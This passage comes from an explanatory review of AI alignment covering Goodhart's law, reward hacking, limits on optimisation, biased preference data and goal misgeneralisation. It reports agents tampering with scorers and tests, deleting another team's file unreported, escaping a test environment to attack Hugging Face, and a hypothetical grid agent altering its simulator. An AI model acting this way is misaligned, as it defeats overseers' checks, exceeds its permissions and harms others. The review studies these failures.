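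This part of the study was exploratory, and the pool of only about 20 tweets may have included few polite ones from political opponents. The audit also captured a single moment and did not measure lasting effects on people's attitudes. Its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. However, a later study, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), supports the main result. It found a weak negative correlation between the values people say they hold and those that X's ranking promotes, possibly because people reply to posts they disagree with.

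### Preferences and values

Recording preferences more accurately would not solve the problem if preferences are the wrong thing to record. In their review, Smart and colleagues found that most alignment research uses preferences to stand in for values, and that 87% of the papers they read used some form of utility maximisation, in which a system maximises a number that represents what people prefer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that a preference only ranks one option above another and leaves out the reasons. A resident may prefer a folk concert to a foreign film because the concert continues a tradition, because subtitles are tiring, or because the concert hall is closer to home. These reasons lead to different predictions about whether the resident would go to a dubbed film next door.

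Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think of preferences as the result of a process in which people judge options by several standards, such as beauty or helpfulness, weigh these judgements against one another where they can, and then decide. A system that learns only the decisions may fail when the options change, because it has not learned how people reached those decisions. The researchers accept that a single reward can be adequate for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people usually know how to trade quality against cost, but they object to using such rewards for assistants that help someone across many parts of life.

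Preferences also adapt to what is available. Residents who have never seen foreign theatre may not ask for it, so a service that follows their preferences will keep offering what it already offers. One proposed remedy is to satisfy the preferences people would have if they were better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider this only a partial solution, because some changes in what people care about do not come from better information. If a resident takes up the local dance and gradually loses interest in theatre, neither set of preferences is better informed.

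They propose aligning AI systems with standards suited to their social roles, such as those of a good assistant, and having the people affected agree on these standards. For the cultural service, this could mean writing down what a good programme planner should do, including offering people things they have not asked for. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) replies that these standards can also conflict, with no common scale for comparing them. A good planner should protect old traditions and introduce new works, and the role does not determine how many slots each should get. The paper also predicts that preference data will remain important because there is so much of it.

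Asking people what they value also has problems. Economists have usually trusted people's choices more than their answers, because answers may not predict behaviour and may reflect what people think a researcher wants to hear. Answers can also change depending on when people are asked. The timeline built from stated preferences mostly removed posts from the other political side. A city that wants its residents to be open to unfamiliar ideas could likewise end up with less variety if it gives them what they say they want.

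Some of these problems depend on how people are asked. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) asked 20 young adults to design a news feed for an invented person, partly so they would feel less pressure to present themselves well. The participants chose more reliable sources than those in a feed built for engagement, but also kept posts that were entertaining and relevant to the person. An earlier survey had found a gap between what each participant said and did, so the study cannot show how common such gaps are. People may also choose more virtuously for someone else than for themselves.

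Many people have no clear answer ready when asked what they want. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a browser extension that lets people say what they want from YouTube's short videos and adjusts the feed to match. In a ten-day trial with 15 people, one group got occasional prompts while watching, and the other had to remember to update their preferences themselves. The prompted group revised their preferences 11.5 times on average, compared with 0.14 times for the other group. Videos they wanted made up 49% of their feeds, compared with 20% in the other group. The trial was very small, but the difference in revisions suggests that a single questionnaire would miss much of what people come to want.

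Platforms can rank content using both behaviour and survey answers. Milli and colleagues report that several already do, and that using the answers can help to keep users. But clicks are far more plentiful than answers, so engagement still dominates. When behaviour and answers disagree, more data of either kind may not explain why. If residents say they want foreign films but don't attend, they may have been trying to sound cultured, or the screenings may start after the last bus has left.

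## How accurate an objective must be under strong optimisation

Archive visits were a reasonable measure of participation as long as one visitor in ten went on to join a dance group. Many objectives similarly agree with the true value in nearly every case anyone has checked. Whether that is accurate enough depends on how strongly the objective is optimised. A thorough search ends at the highest available score, which may be one of the few cases where the score is wrong.

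### Goodhart's law

This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) apply it to language models in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of how models exploit flaws in their rewards. Early in training, answers with higher rewards are usually better. Stronger optimisation moves the model towards answers that were rare in the reward model's training data, and the reward for these answers depends more on surface features such as length or an authoritative tone.

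Suppose the cultural service receives 10,000 proposals for its opening night, and software scores each description from 0 to 10. For 9,990 proposals, the score equals the true value, and the scores are spread evenly from 0 to just under 10. The other ten come from a promoter who packed the descriptions with phrases about heritage. The software gives all ten a score of 10, but the events are worth 0. Across all 10,000 proposals, the correlation between score and true value is 0.99. The table shows what happens if the service picks one at random from those with the highest scores.

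| Proposals the service picks from | Average true value |
|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 5.0 |
| Top 5,000 | 7.5 |
| Top 1,000 | 9.4 |
| Top 100 | 9.0 |
| Top 20 | 5.0 |
| Top 10 | 0 |

Being more selective helps at first because it removes weak proposals. But the promoter's ten proposals always remain, so they make up 1% of the top 1,000 and half of the top 20.

A lower correlation can be less dangerous. Suppose instead that every score contains some random error, and that true values and errors follow bell curves of the same width. The correlation is then only 0.71, but the proposal with the highest score is still likely to be very good. On average, its true value is half as far above the mean as its score. So the correlation matters less than whether the highest scores come mainly from good events or from large errors. Large errors are especially likely among the highest scores when someone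 writes proposals to score well with the software, as the promoter did.

### One wrong rating at a railway junction

Human values are fragile if optimising a slightly wrong version of them leads to a bad world. Cross and colleagues, who credit the term to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, illustrate the idea with an AI agent that controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. Turning slows a train down, so people rate the outcome 0.9 if both go straight on, 0.7 if only the second turns off and 0.4 if only the first does. If both turn, they crash, which people rate 0. The agent gives the same first three ratings but rates the crash 1.0.

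To vary the optimisation pressure, Cross and colleagues use a formula called a Boltzmann optimiser. It multiplies each outcome's starting probability by e^(k × rating), where k is the strength of optimisation, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. If all four outcomes start out equally likely and k = 1, the crash has a weight of 2.72 out of a total of 8.68, or a probability of 31%.

| Strength (k) | Probability of a crash | Average rating by the agent | Average true value | Average true value if the agent rated the crash 0 |
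|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 1.00 | 0 | 0.90 |

The true value falls from the start because one error among four outcomes is enough to make the correlation between the agent's ratings and people's slightly negative, at −0.13. Rarer errors need stronger optimisation to do harm. If the same formula chose among the 10,000 proposals, with scores divided by ten, the average true value would rise from 0.50 to 0.89 at k = 10 and fall back to 0.50 only when k reached about 1,000.

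### What a test would have to rule out

Cross and colleagues imagine testing an agent before deployment and accepting it if its ratings differ from people's for no more than a certain share of outcomes. They call the agent's ratings catastrophic if optimising them without limit brings the expected true value down to that of the worst outcome, whatever the starting probabilities and the method of optimisation.

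If people consider no outcome perfect (a rating of 1), ratings that make an agent prefer the worst outcome can pass any test that tolerates a single error. The proof changes only the worst outcome's rating, raising it to 1. At the junction, a test that tolerates errors on a quarter of outcomes would accept the agent that prefers a crash. With 20 switches, the test would have to reject an agent that was wrong about just one of more than a million combinations.

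The result is milder if people consider many outcomes perfect. Catastrophic ratings must then lower every perfect outcome as well as raise the worst one, because otherwise a perfect outcome would tie for first place. If 200,000 of a million outcomes are perfect, a test can tolerate 200,000 errors and still rule out all catastrophic ratings. This version of the theorem assumes that people give at least three different ratings. A tie can still do a lot of harm. If people gave 1.0 to the outcome where both trains go straight on, and the agent gave 1.0 to both that outcome and the crash, the Boltzmann optimiser would cause a crash half the time.

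When outcomes vary continuously, no test of this kind is strict enough, even one that ignores small differences, because ratings can match people's almost everywhere and still have a narrow spike at the worst outcome.

These tests limit how often the ratings are wrong, but a limit on how large any error can be would protect people much better. If every rating were within 0.05 of the true value, the outcome with the highest rating would be at most 0.1 worse than the best one. But nobody can check every outcome in a large world, and the worst outcomes are the hardest to test.

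Errors in how an agent trades one good thing off against another do more limited damage. Cross and colleagues prove that if an agent wants more of every feature people care about, such errors can lead it to any efficient outcome, meaning one where getting more of one feature requires accepting less of another. For example, a restaurant agent that cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction could still sacrifice satisfaction completely. In the city, every season that uses all 100 slots is efficient, so the wrong trade-offs could lead to a season of only heritage works. This would reduce the true value from 17.32 to 10, the lowest these errors could make it.

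The theorems prove that a catastrophic agent can pass the test, but they don't prove that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues describe the ratings in their proof as not particularly natural, and expect the most natural ratings that pass a strict test to agree well with people's ratings. To estimate the risk, researchers would need to know which ratings training tends to produce. There is some evidence that training favours simple functions, and an agent that rates three outcomes correctly but rates crashes highly seems to need a special exception, which would make its function less simple. But how simple a function is depends on the language used to describe it, so researchers cannot yet use this preference to calculate how likely training is to produce a catastrophic agent.

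### How much information a safe objective needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) calculate how much information about people's preferences an objective must contain. They study consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes regardless of how the system achieves them. The alternative is to score actions directly, as when developers train a system to imitate people. Scoring outcomes lets a designer reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one, but it also rewards methods the designer would never have allowed.

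In their model, the designer fixes a proxy, and a very capable system then learns how the world works and maximises the proxy. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold set between the outcomes produced by two robots. The first robot acts without any information about the world or people's preferences. It will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second is superintelligent and maximises a random function of its camera images. It would rearrange the world to produce the images that score highest, which would probably be disastrous.

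Marklund and colleagues give the example of an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages occur because the grid shuts down to protect itself when sensor readings are too high, so the agent raises the limits that trigger a shutdown. It then changes the simulator so that the software still passes the tests, and the grid is at risk of a serious blackout. The designer could correct the reward once someone noticed this trick, but they argue that there are too many possible tricks to rule out in advance.

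Their main theorem gives a minimum amount of information for an objective that keeps the system above the safety threshold:

information in bits ≥ D / a

Here a is the probability that a capable system could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, taking the outcome for which this is highest. D measures how hard it is to pick out a safe outcome:

D = t log₂(t/r) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − r))

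The threshold is t, and r is slightly more than the true value expected from maximising a random objective. Dividing by a, the probability that an outcome is achievable, makes the requirement much larger because a single known safe outcome may be impossible to reach. If each outcome is achievable one time in a million, the system needs something like a list of a million safe alternatives.

With a threshold of 0.5 and an r of 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If a is one in a million, the objective needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. Many photographs take up more space than that, but a person choosing between two answers supplies at most one bit, so it would take at least 4 million comparisons. Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for the software agent, describing one safe outcome might take terabytes and a sufficient list might contain millions or billions of outcomes. These figures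 are illustrative, and the theorem does not determine which of them is realistic.

The result also assumes that learning about one outcome gives no information about any other. Real preferences don't work this way, since residents who enjoyed a season with 33 heritage works would probably enjoy one with 34. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version in which outcomes form groups, and everything in a group is equally good. They argue that this may not help much, because similar outcomes may be achievable or impossible together. But a broad group such as "the power stays on and nobody gets hurt" contains so many outcomes that a capable system could nearly always reach one of them. If everything in the group really were safe, *a* would be close to 1 and the bound would shrink to a few bits. However, it is difficult to describe a group this broad without including something terrible.

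Another assumption is that the designer fixes the objective before the system learns about the world. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that designers could do better by giving feedback as they watch the system act, and that the system could ask about outcomes it is unsure of. When preferences are likely to change, Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, recommends training a system to predict outcomes and applying preferences afterwards. The city could then replace its formula without retraining its software, if staff knew how to use the predictions. Neither approach helps if the system acts too quickly for anyone to correct it.

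Finally, the model assumes that the system is still maximising its objective when people use it. Developers usually stop training a system before they deploy it, so its parameters no longer change. Marklund and colleagues leave open when such a system is safe. It may follow habits that earned high rewards in training without searching for every new way to earn them.

### Evidence from trained systems

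In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that the gap between the reward and the true quality of a language model's answers grew predictably with stronger optimisation. Wang and colleagues report in their survey that too much training against a flawed reward eventually makes answers worse while their rewards keep rising.

Later work covered by the survey found the same pattern in methods that do not train a separate reward model, sometimes before a model had seen all its training data once. The pattern also appears without further training, when a system generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. In the city example, keeping the highest-scoring of 10 randomly chosen proposals gives an average true value of 9.0, and keeping the highest-scoring of 30 gives 9.4. With 1,000, the average drops to 3.7 because the sample usually includes at least one of the promoter's proposals.

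A reward model that does better in tests is not always a better objective. On validation tasks, reward models that reason before they judge consistently beat those that judge immediately. This advantage shrinks and often reverses when developers use the reward models to train another model. Validation uses ordinary answers, whereas training pushes the other model towards answers that the reward model overrates.

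Human raters often prefer longer answers because length looks like thoroughness, so models trained on their judgements add repetition and empty phrases. Automatic checks avoid this bias but have other flaws. A program that checks only the final answer to a mathematics problem gives the same reward to a valid proof and to a lucky guess with invented reasoning. An agent told to make its code pass a set of tests may rewrite the tests instead.

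Wang and colleagues attribute all these failures to compressing complex human aims into a simple score, and call over-optimisation a "structural guarantee". This seems too strong, since V is also a single number and maximising it would do no harm. A score causes trouble when the system can find bad outcomes that score as high as good ones, or higher.

Most published examples of reward hacking are harmless, as Marklund and colleagues note, but in a harmful case in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

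### What cheating rates measure

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker runs each of 20 models through 25 scenarios several times and compares how often they cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a file another team was using and did not report it.

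OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and, as Faisal reports, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The gap between the best and worst models is far too wide to be chance, but small differences mean little, since the 4.1% estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 has a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8%.

All 20 models face the same scenarios with the same loopholes, so the differences come from the models, and these rates do not measure how badly the tasks are specified. GPT-6.2 Astra's low rate shows that it rarely uses these loopholes, which another model could still exploit.

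The differences might reflect flaws in the objectives developers used in training, but a cheating rate cannot show this either. The US standards agency NIST distinguishes loopholes in training tasks, which can teach a model to cheat, from loopholes in evaluation tasks. A model may also have learned to seek reward itself, which is a fault of learning rather than of any one task.

Instructions can also change how often models cheat, even when the scoring stays the same. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises in which they had to find a hidden string of text. Some models cheated by searching the internet for published solutions or reading the string from the test system's files. Stricter instructions reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, although the check for the correct string was just as easy to fool. Under the strictest instructions, four models cheated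 more, and cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test system. This fits Marklund and colleagues' argument that it is hard to list every trick in advance.

Whether an agent cheats also depends on what other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with about 20,000 agents, in which 33% cheated when the record of their teammates' work was empty and 94% cheated after seeing a cheat that had been accepted.

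Sometimes it is unclear whether a model has cheated. Minh Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated a test that asked OpenAI's Astra to play chess so that researchers could measure "your ability". Astra used a chess program in all 20 games and never disclosed it. When Minh Hoang added that ability meant only the model's own knowledge and reasoning, Astra used the program in none of five games. The first instruction could be read two ways, and a model trained to use tools might well choose the wrong one, though its failure to disclose the program is harder to excuse.

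Evaluators can also miss cheating. Efroni (2026) warns in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human inspection and AI judges can be unreliable. Efroni instead plants loopholes in tasks so that a program can detect when a model uses them. This gives a more reliable count, but only of the planted loopholes.

### Limiting optimisation pressure

If an objective cannot be accurate everywhere, designers can limit how hard a system optimises it. Marklund and colleagues prove that limited optimisation can be useful as well as safe, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. For any limit on how much information an objective can contain about people's preferences, however small, some objective within that limit does better than acting without any information, provided it is optimised by the right amount. The theorem requires only that some of the best uninformed ways of acting sometimes turn out better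 than others. It does not show how to find the right objective or amount of optimisation, and the improvement may be tiny.

Their method limits pressure by subtracting a penalty for moving away from a safe starting policy. The resulting probabilities follow the Boltzmann optimiser's formula, with ways of acting in place of outcomes. Developers of language models commonly use this kind of penalty to keep a model close to its original version. Gans also treats training on human feedback as this kind of reweighting, and warns that it can worsen the effects of a wrong reward.

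How well the penalty works depends on the starting point. Suppose the starting point is a careful human signaller's habits, which give a crash a probability of one in a million and make the other three outcomes equally likely. At a strength of 10, the agent that rates a crash 1.0 raises the average true value from 0.67 to 0.87, and the probability of a crash is still only about 7 in a million. At a strength of about 127, a crash becomes as likely as both trains going straight on.

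Stopping training early also limits pressure, but the reward cannot show when to stop because it keeps rising.

Quantilisers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, choose at random from a top share of options instead of always taking the best one. In the table of proposals, a quantiliser that uses the top tenth picks one of the promoter's events 1% of the time, compared with 0.1% for a random choice. Using the top tenth can make a bad option at most ten times as likely as it would be under a random choice. That may be acceptable for an opening night but not for a railway, where a 1% risk of a crash per decision means a 63% chance of at least one crash in 100 decisions.

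Limiting optimisation in this way lowers performance when the objective is right. If all the software's scores were correct, choosing at random from the top tenth would give an average true value of 9.5, while taking the highest score would give almost 10. The loss is much greater when good options are rare. If one in a million possible treatments cures a disease, a random choice from the top tenth finds it at most once in 100,000 tries. People who hope AI will discover things beyond human reach therefore have a strong reason to loosen the limit.

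Cross and colleagues suggest that systems like quantilisers could also be easier to correct, because a system that maximises its objective might try to get around a correction. But someone still has to choose the size of the top share. For the city, the best choice depends on how many of the highest-scoring proposals are bad, which the service can't learn from the scores alone.

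## Limited data about what people value

Suppose the cultural service has the right goal, which is to divide the season as the residents would, and a safe way to pursue it. It only has to find out what they want. To keep its survey short, it leaves out the practice sessions and asks whether the next free slot should go to a heritage work or an unfamiliar one.

The answers can still mislead the service. There may be too few of them, they may come from the wrong people, or they may fit two explanations equally well. Collecting more answers in the same way helps only if there were too few. (How to combine the answers of people who disagree is a separate problem.)

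### A large survey of the wrong people

Suppose older residents choose heritage 70% of the time and younger residents 30% of the time. Each group makes up half of the city, so the true figure is 50%. The service runs the survey through a phone app, and 90% of the answers come from younger residents. The result is

0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 70% = 34%

The usual margin of error for a share p among n answers is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). If the sample is random, the true figure will be within this margin of the result in about 95% of surveys. The formula doesn't account for who answered, so the margin shrinks as more answers come in, even if they all have the same bias.

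| Sample | Expected result | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 400 answers, 90% from younger residents | 34% | 4.6 points |
| 40,000 answers, 90% from younger residents | 34% | 0.5 points |
| 100 answers from a random sample | 50% | 9.8 points |
| 10 answers from a random sample | 50% | 31 points |

With 40,000 answers, the service would be almost certain of a figure that is 16 points too low. A random sample of 10 people would typically be off by about as much, but the service could at least see from the margin of error that the figure was uncertain.

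*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) describes a case of what statisticians call the big data paradox, in which a large but biased sample creates false confidence in a wrong estimate. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a survey run through Facebook collected about 250,000 responses a week from American adults. By May 2021, it overestimated the share who had received a first vaccine dose by 17 percentage points, making it no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than 10 people. A carefully recruited panel of about 1,000 people came much closer to the official figure.

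Part of the explanation is that the error depends on the correlation between people's opinions and whether they answer:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here ρ is that correlation, f is the share of the population that answers, and σ measures how much opinions vary (0.5 when people are evenly split). If the city has 400,000 adults and 40,000 answer, ρ is about −0.11. That tendency is too weak for anyone to notice, but it shifts the result of this very large survey by −0.11 × 3 × 0.5, or about −16 points.

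A service that knows the city's age structure can correct the result by giving each age group half the weight, which brings the estimate back to 50%. With 400 answers, the margin of error rises to about 7.5 points, because half the result now depends on 40 older people. The correction also assumes that older residents who use the app think like those who don't. If older app users choose heritage only 50% of the time, the weighted result is 40%.

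Survey results can contain large errors even after weighting. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys in India with the country's official vaccination records in 2021. The larger survey, with about 25,000 answers at a time, was off by 37 percentage points on average even after weighting, while the smaller one, with about 2,700, was off by 14. Official records revealed these errors, but no register records how much people value tradition, so a city could make an equally large error in measuring that and never find out.

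### Whose values language models express

The data that developers use to train language models can also over-represent people from some countries. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) reports that PRISM, a collection of people's preferences between chatbot answers, has participants from 75 countries, but more than 40% of them are from the United States or the United Kingdom.

*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) examines whose values models express. The researchers put 47 questions from the European Social Survey to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek. These included Schwartz's short questionnaire and questions about trust, climate change and gay rights. The researchers asked each question 20 times, took each model's most common answer and left out questions that any model consistently refused. They compared the models' answers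 with those of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel.

Each person's match with a model on a question is

1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of possible answers

If a person chooses 2 on a five-point scale and the model chooses 4, the match is 0.6. The models' average match across questions and people ranged from 0.58 to 0.75. They matched Swedes best and Bulgarians worst, and the gap of 0.09 between the two countries equals a little under half a step per question on a five-point scale. The models also matched people with more education or a comfortable income better. The match was about 0.05 higher for Protestants than for Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians. When Wightman and colleagues reweighted each country to have the same mix of ages, incomes, education and other characteristics, the gaps between countries hardly changed.

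These scores can favour models that choose the middle of the scale, a weakness similar to the one that made GPT-4o's ratings of posts look better than they were. If a country's answers are spread evenly over a five-point scale, a model that always answers 3 scores 0.76, while one that always answers 5 scores 0.60. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average match and was one of two models that tended to choose the middle. Wightman and colleagues checked that strong or cautious answering styles did not explain their main results, but the ranking of models is less reliable than the differences between countries. They also asked every question in English, and answers to multiple-choice questions may not reflect what a model writes in a conversation.

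The gaps could come from training data with too few Bulgarians, but the study cannot show this. Some gaps may be intentional. Most of the models either supported equal rights for gay people or refused to answer, which makes them match religious conservatives less closely, and a developer may well want this.

A poor match also doesn't prove that a model lacks information about a group. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) compared four models' answers with World Values Survey answers from 13 countries. GPT-5.4's ordinary answers were 0.34 away from a country's answers, where 0 is a perfect match. Some distance is unavoidable because the model gives one answer and a country's people give many. Telling the model where the user lived barely helped. Asking it to answer as a person from that country reduced the distance to 0.31,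 and asking it to predict such a person's answer reduced it to 0.27. GPT-5.4 therefore had information about these countries that it did not use by default. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, each of the three ways of mentioning the country reduced the distance by about 0.02.

Broader samples can help where the information is missing. Agarwal and colleagues selected 100 people from each of 20 countries in a survey with representative samples in 92 countries. They used language models to turn these people's answers into about 500,000 comparisons between a preferred reply and a rejected one. They then trained a small model on the comparisons from one country at a time and checked its replies against national profiles from a separate study of managers. The training reduced the average error by up to 27.7% across five countries.

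A hundred well-chosen people per country were enough to improve the model, but converting their survey answers into comparisons lost some information. A simple program could tell which of the five countries a person came from 89% of the time using the survey answers and 78% using the comparisons. A model trained on data from a whole country may also serve its minorities badly, since Wightman and colleagues found large differences within countries.

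### Answers that fit two explanations

Suppose many of the right people answer. Last season, every heritage work was on a Saturday and every unfamiliar work on a Tuesday. The heritage works sold far more tickets, which could mean that residents prefer heritage works or that they prefer going out on Saturdays.

If both explanations predict that a resident will pick the Saturday heritage work 90% of the time, each ticket sold multiplies the odds between them by 0.9/0.9 = 1. A million tickets leave the service exactly where it started. But if a resident has to choose between heritage on a Tuesday and an unfamiliar work on a Saturday, one explanation predicts heritage 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. A single choice now changes the odds by a factor of 9, and two matching choices change them by a factor of 81. (Some pairs of explanations predict the same choices in every situation,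 and more behavioural data cannot separate those.)

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a well-known early demonstration using the video game CoinRun. The researchers rewarded an agent only for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal. The reward was correct, but nothing in training distinguished "get the coin" from "go right".

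A success rate can hide the problem without a baseline for comparison. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent got the coin in 59% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5%, so the trained agent probably ran into most of its coins by accident.

Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, built the same kind of coincidence into choices about values. They showed language models a series of choices that an invented user made between two AI tools. In one series, the user always prefers a legal tool that avoids harming people and adapts to its users over one that corrects past errors and never changes its methods. The researchers call avoiding harm a deep value and adapting a shallow preference. Because the two always appear together, the examples don't show which one the user cares about. The test separates them by asking the model to predict whether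 the user will choose a harm-avoiding tool that never changes or an error-correcting tool that adapts.

Across nine models, the predictions followed the deep value only 30% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People who were told which value a user held picked the matching tool in 91% of cases, confirming that the descriptions were clear.

Increasing the number of examples from 5 to 40 made almost no difference, which is consistent with the arithmetic in the Saturday concerts example. Telling the models to follow the deeper value raised the rate at which they did so to 33%. Asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%, apparently because their reasoning often focused on surface features. Of the 11 values tested, models followed tradition most often, at 51%. They tended to follow values they rated as distinctive and unpopular, though this is only a correlation.

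Both explanations fit the evidence perfectly, so a model that follows the surface feature is still consistent with it. The low rate shows which explanation the models tend to follow when the evidence leaves the choice open. In real life, two explanations rarely coincide this perfectly, and the models saw the examples only in a prompt, not in training. The newest models tested were from the GPT-4.1 family, so current ones may do better.

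More recent models are still worse at applying a preference in a new situation than at following one that the user has stated. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) tested whether models could infer a preference from an earlier remark that had the same underlying reason. Reminding the models to consider the user's preferences helped. Several models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did better on inferred preferences with the reminder than on stated preferences without it.

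People sometimes can't show what they want because none of the options offers it. Suppose someone tells a chatbot about a bereavement and wants a reply that draws on their faith. If both candidate replies are secular, a religious person's choice may look just like anyone else's. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between replies written to express different values, and 21 language models answered the same everyday questions. The models' English replies covered the range of values preferred by only 41% of people. When a model produced four candidate replies, on average only 15% of the sets included one with traditional values. Collecting more comparisons between replies like these would still teach a developer little about what religious people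 want.

### Examples that break the coincidence

A few well-chosen examples can teach an agent what many ordinary ones cannot. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. The examples don't have to cover every possibility. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere.

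The number of such examples needed depends on the task. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was usually in the corner of a maze. With ordinary training, the mouse kept running to the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in at least about 10% of the training mazes. In a second game, where the cheese was usually on a dish, 1% was enough. Ordinary training rewards a high average score, so if only one maze in 1,000 has its cheese elsewhere, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most a thousandth of the maximum average score.

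Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore used a second program to look for mazes with high regret, where the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible score. A mouse that ignores the cheese does badly when the cheese is far from the corner, so the program selects more of those mazes for training. The strongest version taught the right goal even when the cheese was away from the corner in only one maze in 100,000. But it needed the best possible score for every maze. In a more complicated game with keys and chests, a version that estimated those scores from experience did worse than ordinary training.

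The method also needs a correct reward for the unusual cases. A programmer can easily reward a mouse for finding cheese, but only residents can judge a Tuesday heritage concert, and they may never have thought about one.

Zhang and colleagues found that they could create more informative comparisons for language models by asking a single model to write four replies "that represent diverse values". This raised the share of sets with a traditional reply from 15% to 60%. When they tried to train models to favour particular values, such as traditional or secular ones, replies from one model prompted this way worked much better than ordinary replies from 21 models. For these measurements, GPT-4o classified the replies, and it agreed with the researchers' own labels 80–91% of the time.

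### Choosing what to ask

People will answer only a limited number of questions, so it helps to choose those that reveal the most. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) uses the World Values Survey answers of about 4,000 people to learn which values tend to go together. For a new person, the system estimates how much each unasked question would reveal about their other answers. It asks the most informative one, updates its estimates and repeats until the remaining questions would add little.

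On average, the method stopped after 8 of 131 questions. Those eight provided 94% of the improvement in predictions that the whole questionnaire would have given. The standard method for adaptive questionnaires reached at most 42%, perhaps because it places each person on a single scale. However, the two methods differed in accuracy by only 1.65 percentage points, which implies that even the full questionnaire improved predictions by just over three points.

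All the participants were from the United States or the United Kingdom. The shortcut works because most people's values follow common patterns, so it is likely to misjudge people with unusual combinations of values, such as someone who is devoutly traditional and fond of experimental theatre. Xu and colleagues also warn that survey answers are only modestly related to behaviour.

The same approach can work in conversation. *BED-LLM* (2025) describes a chatbot that tries to work out a user's taste in films by asking the questions whose answers are likely to be most informative. In tests on 200 invented user profiles, its recommendations got higher ratings than those of a chatbot that picked its own questions. A language model gave the ratings, so the result still needs testing with real film-goers.

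*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) recommends that a system ask about what would most affect its decision, which is not always what it is least sure of. The cultural service may have no idea whether residents like opera, but if it cannot afford to stage an opera, it should ask about something else.

### Acting cautiously when unsure

A system often has to act before it has enough evidence. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) presents an agent that handles this by consulting a human mentor whenever a situation is unlike those it has seen. Under standard assumptions, the agent performs nearly as well as the mentor and gradually needs less help, even when some mistakes are irreparable. The proof also assumes that what the agent learns in one situation applies to similar ones.

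An agent without a mentor can choose to do nothing. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that chooses between doing nothing and following habits that work well in familiar situations. The less familiar the situation, the stronger the case for doing nothing. For the service, though, leaving a slot empty is also a loss.

Both methods depend on recognising unfamiliar situations, which is difficult when the evidence fits two explanations. The CoinRun agent had encountered thousands of coins and thousands of right-hand walls, and the only new feature was that the coin was away from the wall. A booking system trained on many heritage works and many Tuesdays could likewise treat its first heritage work on a Tuesday as routine.

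Asking for help is also worthwhile only if the person asked is likely to decide better than the system. If the service's staff are all under 30, asking them about older residents may add little. The system also has to ask while the decision is still reversible, which for the city means before it signs the contracts with the performers.

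## Learning methods that misread or replace the goal

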